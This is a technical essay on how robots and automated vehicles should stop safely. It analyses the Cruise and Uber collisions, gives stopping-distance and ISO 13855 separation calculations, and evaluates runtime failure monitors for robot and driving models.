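In these results, a lower threshold is more cautious, apparently because the trained network's score rises with danger. In the formal definition, a higher threshold is more cautious. Lowering the threshold from 0.57 to 0.47 reduces misses from 185 to 6 per 1,000 unsafe states but raises false alarms from 11 to 380 per 1,000 safe states. The paper relates the 99% detection rate to a safety integrity level, but a detection rate in simulation is only part of what such a level requires.

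The monitor's performance also depends on floor friction. In another simulation test, it detected 88.8% of unsafe states under the default conditions, and changes to joint damping or motor strength barely affected this. With higher friction, the figure dropped to 74.7%, so the share of unsafe states it missed more than doubled. According to the researchers, the robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, but on a grippier floor they stay put, and the robot's forward motion tips it over the edge of its feet. The monitor had not learned to detect this kind of fall, which something as simple as a new rubber mat could make possible.

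A monitor like this can start the stop early, while the robot is still in a state from which stopping works. It can also signal, when somebody presses the button, that an immediate stop would go wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery program for that case, which would move the robot back to a stoppable state before stopping it. The robot would then keep moving for a while after the button was pressed, which is awkward if the person pressed it because of how the robot was moving.

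The robot still needs powered motors to hold the final stance, as it does after a category 2 stop, so it will fall if the battery or the controller then fails. Sitting or kneeling would need less power, but the robot would first have to move into that position.

### Where a car should stop

Other traffic can hit a stopped car. Judged by that risk, the best place to stop is off the road altogether, such as in a car park or the operator's depot. The shoulder or the kerb is next best, and the traffic lane is worst because every driver behind has to notice the car and avoid it.

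The safest places to stop are also the hardest to reach. To stop in its lane, a car needs working brakes and enough steering to follow the lane for a few seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes fairly firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, stops in 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning. It uses only the wheel speeds and the angle of the steering gear to estimate how far the car has travelled and in which direction. Errors in the estimate build up, so the method is suitable only for a short manoeuvre.

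To reach the shoulder, the car must also locate one, check that it is empty, find a gap in the traffic and steer across, which requires working side and rear sensors. Leaving the road can require driving almost normally for minutes. An exit three kilometres away takes 150 seconds to reach at 20 metres per second, and the slip road may end at a junction with pedestrians.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, built this trade-off into its cars. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists the company's five "degraded states", ranked by how much driving ability remains. In state 2 the car can finish its trip and return to the depot. In state 3 it can pull over to the side of the road. In state 4 it slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. In state 5 it has lost its main driving system entirely and brakes quickly in its lane.

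This scheme works only if the car can identify what is wrong with it. Zheng and colleagues note that many fallback methods assume that faults are detected immediately and correctly, whereas real faults, such as calibration drift, are often gradual or ambiguous. Some methods also assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, so the emergency manoeuvre might cause a collision if someone breaks them.

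A rough comparison shows how the choice depends on the fault:

total risk = risk during the manoeuvre + risk while the car stands there.

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for help in a motorway lane carries a 2% chance of a serious collision, and waiting on the shoulder 0.2%. Pulling over is then safer if the manoeuvre itself adds less than 1.8 percentage points of risk. If one camera has failed, the manoeuvre probably adds far less. If the car has just hit something and can't locate what it hit, a person may be under the wheels, and the added risk could be many times higher. Staying in the lane may then be the safest option, particularly on a slow city street.

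A car can also reach a minimal risk condition without stopping in the safest place available. Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the standard vocabulary for automated driving requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 that evening in San Francisco, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at about 22 miles an hour, knocking her into the next lane, and fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

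At 1.83 seconds the vehicle began to move again. It was pulling over to get out of traffic, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The timings come from an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise published the analysis, with large parts blacked out, as an appendix to the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, but even so they describe serious failures.

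According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise designed its cars to often pull over out of traffic after a collision and in other cases to stay where they were, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software located the impact from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and chose to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

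The manoeuvre was also pointless, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was meant to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause, in its public summary of the findings.

Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault. The brakes, motors and sensors worked, and the first stop succeeded. The car then left an acceptable stopped state for one its designers ranked higher. Under Zheng and colleagues' definition, the manoeuvre failed the first condition because it hurt somebody before the car reached its stopping place.

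A check meant for something else ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to spin. By 5.8 seconds after the impact, the mismatch between the wheels had put the car into a degraded state, which triggered a stop. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He adds that the "immediate stop" in Exponent's account was actually gradual, which fits the three more seconds it took. At the average braking of the first stop, the car could have halted from 7.7 miles an hour in about 0.8 seconds.

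The car had other evidence it could have used. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them as a person's. Remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's questions from a distance, were connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung on to the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

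Exponent calculates that, to avoid hitting her at all, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, and that a human driver probably couldn't have managed it. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have been warned by what it had already tracked, a pedestrian stranded in the next lane with a vehicle heading towards her.

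On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the pull-over and the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about both before Cruise met officials that day. Staff played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead.

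Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision in that distance was about 5% to 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without finding the fault.

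The chief executive and other senior staff left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and merge the technical team into its own work on personal vehicles (GM, 2024). KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* links the decision to the events that followed the collision, but GM gave a commercial reason, the time and resources that the robotaxi work required.

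### Stops that get in other people's way

Cruise's car had just hit something, yet it was designed to move off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that public pressure may have contributed to this design. Cruise's cars had repeatedly stranded themselves in San Francisco traffic, and clearing the lane quickly would avoid the city's complaints about blocked streets and emergency crews.

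The complaint was justified, and it applies to more than Cruise. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly reported cases in which a stop caused trouble. In March 2026 a Waymo car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, that left three people dead and 14 needing hospital treatment. The car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and responders had to steer it away by hand. In September 2025 a food delivery robot paused while crossing a Hollywood intersection and held up a fire engine. San Francisco's transport agency reported robotaxis that made unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

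In these cases the machine hit nobody and may have stopped as its designers intended. Their idea of a safe state covered the risk of a collision with the machine but not the risk to a patient waiting elsewhere for an ambulance.

A car that pulls over, as the ranking recommends, can still block traffic. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over but partly blocked traffic, in one case around a ramp, and police had to move them. A car that stops in a wide lane may obstruct less than one that pulls over at the mouth of a ramp or in front of a fire station, so the software needs to account for what a place is used for as well as whether it is empty. Many cars stopping at once make the obstruction far worse, but even one can block a narrow street.

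Tandon and colleagues don't show how common such obstructions are. Their cases come from news reports, hearings and official documents, and they acknowledge that reporting is inconsistent and their sample is small. They also selected stops that went wrong. Nobody reports a robotaxi that avoided running over a fire hose because it stopped for a confusing scene, so we can't tell from these cases whether fewer stops would mean less harm overall.

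### Asking people before moving again

To solve this, Tandon and colleagues propose that cars interact more with people. Cars would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as an order to pull over at the kerb, and get guidance from remote staff when uncertain. Some of this already exists. The researchers cite a model that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, and an independent review which found that certain commercial robotaxis respond to police gestures.

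The 97% accuracy comes from controlled tests with a limited set of gestures, and it is unclear how accurate such models are in smoke, in bad weather or when an officer is half hidden. Misreading three gestures in 100 may be tolerable when a car is choosing a detour, but not when an injured person is in front of it. The car must also judge whether the person waving has authority. Spoken instructions can be incomplete or contradictory, and remote driving depends on a fast, reliable connection. All of these methods need sensors and software whose failure may have caused the stop.

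An advantage of a simple stop is that people can predict it. A paramedic reaching under a car needs to know that it won't move. ISO's emergency stop provides that assurance because it stays in force until somebody resets it, but a car that keeps reassessing the scene can't. In 2022 San Francisco police stopped a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. An officer standing in front of it could not have known that it was about to move.

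Designers can avoid much of this conflict by treating the first stop and any later movement as separate decisions. The first stop can be simple and need nobody's permission. Interaction matters for the later movement, when there is usually more time and a wrong move can be worse than staying still. A car that can still detect its path could pull over by itself after a fault with no collision, such as a dirty sensor. If it has hit anything that might be a person, it should stay put until somebody has checked.

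Koopman similarly recommends that a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He considers a short wait for remote assistance justified even if it holds up traffic. In the Cruise case, waiting perhaps half a minute might have been enough, since the remote staff could see and hear what had happened within seconds.

But remote staff don't fully solve the problem. Koopman found no sign that Cruise's team called the emergency services, and a bystander called them. When rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still, using its communication link, because a tyre was pinning the woman's leg. Only the people beside the car could judge whether moving it would help her or injure her further.

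The Austin ambulance instead needed the car to get out of its way at once, and a rule of waiting for permission makes that slower. Tandon and colleagues report obstructions lasting a few minutes, and responders lose some of that time trying to reach a remote operator. If the car's sensors or main computer have failed, a control that responders can work themselves would help more than better gesture recognition, provided it has safeguards against leaving a minimal risk condition by mistake.

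## Working out whether a stop can come in time

A safe place to stop is no help if the machine hits somebody before it gets there. To check whether it can stop in time, engineers add up every delay from the moment a hazard appears until the machine is at a standstill, then compare the total with the time or distance available. It is easy to count only from the stop command and leave out the time the software takes to notice that something is wrong.

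### Where the time goes

The total time has five parts. Their lengths differ so much between machines that measured cases are more useful than averages. Several examples below come from the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the records of the Uber test car that hit her.

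| Part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A sensor measures the hazard | Up to 0.1 s if the sensor scans ten times a second |
| Recognising | Software works out that the measurement means danger | 4.4 s in Tempe |
| Deciding | The system settles on a stop, perhaps after a further check | 1 s in Tempe |
| Sending the command | The signal reaches the brakes and they begin to act | Unclear in Tempe whether 0.18 s was enough |
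| Braking | The machine slows to a standstill | 2.1 s for the Tempe car from 44 mph at full braking |

The first four parts can be much shorter than they were in Tempe. In the Cruise collision, by Exponent's timings, the car issued its braking command about half a second after the pedestrian landed in the lane. Industrial robots can be faster still. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide to placing sensors around machines, assumes 0.3 seconds for a typical robot, including the time it takes to stop moving. A stop that a person has to trigger usually takes longer, particularly if they are in a remote centre and busy with another vehicle.

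Learned models make the biggest difference to recognition. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to a machine, triggers when anything breaks a beam. A driving model has to identify an object, or at least predict where it is going, before treating it as a hazard, and there is no fixed limit on how long that takes.

### An obstacle 40 metres ahead

A vehicle needs the following distance to stop:

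*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the total delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance, which is the *v*/*a* seconds the vehicle takes to stop multiplied by its average speed of *v*/2.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop, however fast its computer is. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, the car covers another 5 metres and stops after about 28 metres, about 12 metres short of the obstacle.

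With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car covers almost 27 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 13.1 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

√(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 13.1) ≈ 11.7 metres per second, or about 26 mph.

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Stops 12 m short |
| 0.9 s | Stops 1 m short |
| 1.0 s | Hits the obstacle at 7 mph |
| 1.2 s | Hits it at 17 mph |
| 1.5 s | Hits it at 26 mph |
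| 2.0 s | Hits it at 36 mph |
| 2.3 s | Hits it at 40 mph, before the brakes act |

The car can stop in time only if the delay is no longer than about 0.96 seconds. Just beyond that limit, the impact speed rises steeply, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A car that is one metre short of the distance it needs hits the obstacle at about 8 mph. After the 1.5-second delay, the car hits the obstacle with a little over 40% of its original kinetic energy.

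Driving more slowly shortens both the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance, which shrinks with the square of the speed. Even with the 1.5-second delay, the car could stop within 40 metres from any speed up to about 34 mph. A slippery surface lengthens the braking distance. If the tyres can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, braking from 40 mph takes all 40 metres, so any delay means a collision.

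### How far a person must be from a robot arm

With a fixed robot arm, it is the person who approaches. The designer therefore has to decide how far from the arm a sensor must detect somebody for the arm to stop before they reach it. ISO 13855 is the international standard for this calculation. It grew out of a European standard of 1998, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), and ISO published the current, third edition in November 2024 to replace the one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

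*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

- *S* is the separation distance, the least distance allowed between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard.
- *K* is the person's approach speed: 1,600 millimetres per second for walking, or 2,000 for a hand or arm over short distances.
- *T* is the time from the sensor's triggering until the danger is over. It includes the response of the safety equipment, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.
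- *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far part of the body can get past the sensor before triggering it.
- *Z* covers further allowances, such as measurement errors.

DGUV works through an example with a robot beneath an overhead sensor that monitors a three-dimensional zone. In 0.3 seconds a walking person covers 480 millimetres. The sensor reliably detects objects at least 55 millimetres thick, which is enough for an upper arm but not a hand, so a hand and forearm could reach 388 millimetres into the zone unnoticed. DGUV adds 50 millimetres for errors in locating the person and 55 because an object may have to be fully inside the zone before the sensor registers it:

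*S* = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 millimetres.

A sensor that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more might miss the whole arm, so the reaching allowance rises to 850 millimetres and the separation distance to 1,450. The finer sensor shortens the separation distance by 477 millimetres, almost exactly as much as making the robot stop instantly would. For a scanner that covers the floor and detects only legs, Leuze's *Parallel approach* gives a fixed reaching allowance of 1,200 millimetres, because a person can lean over the zone.

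A heavier load or a faster arm lengthens *T*. *Appendix C* of an Epson robot manual charts stopping time against arm speed for several loads. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose DGUV's 0.3 seconds consists of 0.1 seconds of reaction and 0.2 seconds of braking, and the brakes apply a constant torque. The braking time is then proportional to the arm's speed multiplied by the moment of inertia of the arm and its load, which measures how hard they are to slow down.

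| Robot | Total time *T* | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| As in DGUV's example | 0.3 s | 973 mm |
| Load raises the inertia by half | 0.4 s | 1,133 mm |
| Arm moves twice as fast | 0.5 s | 1,293 mm |
| Both | 0.7 s | 1,613 mm |
| Original load and speed, plus Epson's allowance for one failure | 0.8 s | 1,773 mm |

Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres to the required safety distance. Epson's allowance adds 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and assumes that each axis keeps moving until it reaches its mechanical end stop. That extra movement doesn't lengthen the distance in DGUV's example, because the example already treats everything within the robot's reach as hazardous.

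Real arms follow this proportion only roughly, partly because brake condition affects a category 0 stop. Pilz advises designers who measure *T* to use the longest of ten measurements.

The formula also depends on how people behave. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 or over. Somebody running at 4 metres per second would cover the 973 millimetres in 0.24 seconds and reach the arm while it was still moving. In DGUV's studies with test subjects, some people kept well clear of a detection zone, while others entered it if the stop hardly affected their output. Making every zone larger can give workers more reason to bypass it, so DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard.

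The 2024 edition adds the distance a mobile machine travels while stopping. Suppose the warehouse cart needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes from 1.5 metres per second to zero in one second. It travels 1.2 metres in those 1.3 seconds, while a person walking towards it covers about 2.1 metres. The two must therefore be nearly 3.3 metres apart when the scanner triggers, before any of the other allowances are added.

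The worker in that example stepped out 1.5 metres ahead of the cart. If the worker stood still, the cart would stop 30 centimetres short. If the worker kept walking towards it, they would collide after about half a second, with the cart still moving at more than a metre per second.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in a Volvo XC90 SUV on a public road in Tempe, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise it. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 44 mph.

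| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her about 107 m ahead; the system classified her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
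| 1.5 s | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ended; the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

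The sensors had followed her for more than four seconds, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it couldn't tell that she was crossing the road. The designers also hadn't programmed the system to expect that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although their own test drivers sometimes met people doing so.

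Uber's engineers added the next delay deliberately because they were worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate known as jerk. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no signal that the delay had begun.

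If the car could still avoid the collision after the second had passed, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began and travelled nearly 19 metres during that second. Stopping would have taken almost 27 metres at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, so it was already too late to stop within that limit. But full braking at that rate from the start of the suppression would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17.

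The jerk limit would have prevented most of that reduction as well. At 5 metres per second cubed, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to its full permitted braking, more than the 1.2 seconds it had left, and would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The SUV could brake harder than either limit allowed. Tempe police tests at the site found that its braking averaged about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, with no delay, it would have had just enough room to stop.

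So the delay against false alarms mainly removed the chance to soften the collision. The car could have prevented it comfortably if the software had recognised the emergency sooner. It travelled about 85 metres between the first detection and that recognition, and at the first detection it needed only 28 metres to stop.

Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't give priority to one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

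Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak supervision of operators, who tend to pay less attention as automation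 becomes more reliable. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The operator's distraction doesn't excuse the design. Uber relied on her as the main protection in an emergency, but the car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when even an attentive person could have done almost nothing.

Uber resumed testing nine months later. It had removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and kept Volvo's system switched on. The software now retained an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Uber also reported no increase in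 false alarms, but it was then testing at 25 mph or less, so this is weak evidence that a car at 45 mph could do without the delay.

### Which failures leave enough time

The distance to a hazard, *D*, sets two limits on the delay. If the brakes act within (*D* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v* seconds, the vehicle stops short of a stationary hazard. If they act after *D*/*v* seconds, the vehicle has already hit it. If they act between those two times, they can only soften the collision, unless the person or object moves out of the way in time, as in most of Volvo's simulations.

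A stop can prevent harm from many faults that develop while the machine still has room to stop. If a camera fails on an empty road, the car may have hundreds of metres to react. If the planner ignores a broken-down lorry 150 metres ahead, a car at 40 mph has about seven seconds before it must start braking, so even a slow monitor with its own sensor could prevent the collision. In the Cruise case, stopping immediately once the car moved off again could have prevented most of the dragging, but not the first impact.

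When a vehicle recognises a danger late, as in the Tempe crash, braking can often only reduce the impact. A system designed to brake only when it can prevent the collision loses most of the benefit of braking in those cases. Braking as soon as the system recognises the danger, and as hard as the road surface and the traffic behind allow, matters more than working out whether the car will stop in time.

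Some failures leave almost no time to stop. If a robot's gripper is 10 centimetres from somebody's hand and starts moving towards it at one metre per second, it reaches the hand in 0.1 seconds, but a robot like DGUV's takes 0.3 seconds to stop. At a quarter of that speed, the gripper takes 0.4 seconds to reach the hand, so the robot can stop in time. ISO's third edition defines a safety function called speed and separation control, which automatically changes the machine's speed or path as people come nearer.

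Cars face the same problem when something blocks their view. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which respond after detecting a hazard, from proactive ones, which keep a safe option open while a hazard is still uncertain. They give the example of a driver who prepares to brake when approaching a partly hidden crosswalk.

Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds can stop in time from about 22 mph. If the delay is 1.5 seconds, the car must be going no faster than about 12 mph. A slower model can therefore be just as safe there, but only if the car passes the van at little more than half the speed. Passengers and the drivers behind may not accept 12 mph past every parked van, and Zheng and colleagues list avoiding excessive caution as one aim of such planning.

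Uber's 25 mph limit had the same effect. From that speed, with the suppression removed and the jerk limit raised, the car needs about 11 metres to stop. Even if the software had again recognised the danger only 22 metres away, the car would have stopped in about half that distance.

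## Deciding what triggers the stop

The brakes of the Uber car in Tempe worked, but nothing triggered them in time. The trigger for a stop can be a sensor, a program or a person. The choice determines which failures stop the machine and how often it stops when nothing is wrong.

### Fixed limits on distance, speed and force

The simplest automatic trigger stops the machine when a measurement, such as the distance to the nearest person, the speed of an arm or the force of a contact, passes a fixed limit. It works regardless of the cause, so it covers some failures that nobody foresaw. It misses harm that happens while the measurements stay within their limits. For example, an arm that moves slowly and gently can still pour boiling water over somebody's hand.

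*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for robots that work beside people. The installer sets a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor converts each set of readings into a risk level and an action.

| Readings | Risk level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No limit crossed | Safe | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Warning | Slow down |
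| Person within the stop distance, or contact force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can both run a program and check proofs about it. The main proofs hold for every choice of limits and every set of readings:

- The monitor never chooses an action that its safety policy forbids at the current risk level.
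- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe".
- It always chooses the mildest action that the policy allows.

Testing alone could not establish this, since it covers only the situations someone tries, and Rashid's case study tests seven. The proofs rule out, for example, a programming error that would let the robot carry on in a situation the program has classed as dangerous.

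The three guarantees apply to the numbers the monitor receives, even if those numbers are wrong. Suppose the stop distance is 1 metre, a person is standing 0.4 metres from the arm, and a dirty scanner reports 2.5 metres. The monitor lets the robot continue, and the arm can hit the person without violating any of the guarantees. Rashid's proof doesn't cover the collection of sensor data. Rashid also leaves the choice of limits to whoever installs the system, so the theorems would hold even with a stop distance of one centimetre. The monitor uses the same stop distance at every speed, so the installer has to choose one long enough for the robot's fastest movement.

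Nobody has yet connected this monitor to a physical robot or a live sensor. Its proofs rule out errors in the decision logic, but much of the trouble in both the Tempe and Cruise collisions came from incorrect perception of the scene.

### A simple checker with a veto

Engineers can also check what the machine is about to do. The planner, which may be a large learned model, proposes a path, and a much simpler program rejects any path that would bring the machine too close to an obstacle. Recognising a bad path is generally easier than finding a good one, so the checker can be small enough for engineers to inspect line by line.

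The checker has to look far enough ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares look-aheads of one to eight steps. With one or two steps, the checker reacted too late to keep the vehicle's mission achievable. Looking further ahead mostly increased false rejections. On fault-free drives, these rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, but fell to 2% at eight, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact trend.

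 The researchers settled on four steps as the best compromise.

Some dangers develop too quickly even for a checker that works well. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests two alarms in 2,000 navigation scenarios, one based on distance to an obstacle and the other on strain in the planner's calculations. It tunes each to sound in about 10% of harmless scenarios. In 309 of the 316 collisions, a warning could have led to useful braking, if only for a moment. Neither alarm sounded in time in 78 of those 309, about a quarter. An alarm did sound in all 78, and the better of the two was typically only 0.05 seconds late. More sensitive settings might have caught many of these cases, but they would also have caused more false alarms.

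A checker must also be able to override the planner. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a case in which animals were crossing the road and a rule-based checker requested braking. The software scored that request against the planner's normal path and chose the normal path because it scored higher. The car then braked too late to prevent a collision.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor measures how far the current input is from the data that trained the model. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the numbers that a robot model computes just before it chooses its actions. They record the average *μ* of these numbers over the training data, and a matrix *Σ* that describes how they vary together. A new input that produces the numbers *f* gets the score

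(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

For a single number, the score is its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations and then squared. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9. The matrix extends the calculation to many numbers at once, so a combination can score highly even if each number looks normal alone.

A stop triggered by unfamiliar inputs can still halt a vehicle that is in no danger, though, or miss danger in a familiar scene. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether novelty scores predict planning errors, such as a path that strays more than 2 metres on average from an expert's. One score, based on the model's overhead map of the scene, had an AUROC of 0.526, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a 52.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen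 success. Guessing would give 50%. A monitor trained on examples of planning errors did much better.

Seligmann and colleagues therefore add a second signal. Their robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the model is probably failing. The monitor sounds an alarm if either signal is high, and it adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning cycle. Over six real tasks, the combination was more dependable than either signal alone.

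The detector can still miss a confident mistake, such as when a robot smoothly performs a task other than the one it was given. The warehouse cart might fail in the same way if a crouching worker looks enough like boxes that the cart plans a steady path past the worker. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone to keep people safe.

### Predicting that a task will fail

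*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that combines novelty with uncertainty about what to do next. At each step, FIPER samples many possible action sequences and measures how widely they scatter. It needs only successful runs for calibration, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The researchers tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and compared several alarm rules.

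| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Changes during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Changes during the run | 100% | 95% |

The last rule catches every failure by flagging almost everything. The researchers preferred the first rule, which raised the alarm on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. We can't tell from this figure how many seconds remained before the robot made its mistake.

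In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) monitor a robot with a small network that reads the robot model's internal numbers at each step. They count an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the mistake, and they use another AI model, Gemini, to find when the mistake happens in videos of failed runs. They train the monitor on what happened before each mistake, because if they trained it on the aftermath, it would learn to recognise failures that had already occurred.

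To set the alarm threshold, they choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. Their method accepts a threshold only if the data show with 90% confidence that it meets both limits, and otherwise reports that it can't find one. They repeated this 14 times on simulated tasks with different training and test data. The percentages below are averages over the repetitions in which the method found a threshold.

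| Maximum false-alarm rate | Threshold found | Familiar tasks: caught early / false alarms | New tasks: caught early / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 58% / 10% | 37% / 16% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 85% / 31% | 78% / 59% |

A false alarm here means at least one alarm during a successful run. On a real robot arm, the monitor scored 47.6 out of 100 for early detection on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones, where random guessing would score about 20. Podolinsky and colleagues don't report warning times in seconds, so the results don't show whether a robot would have had time to stop.

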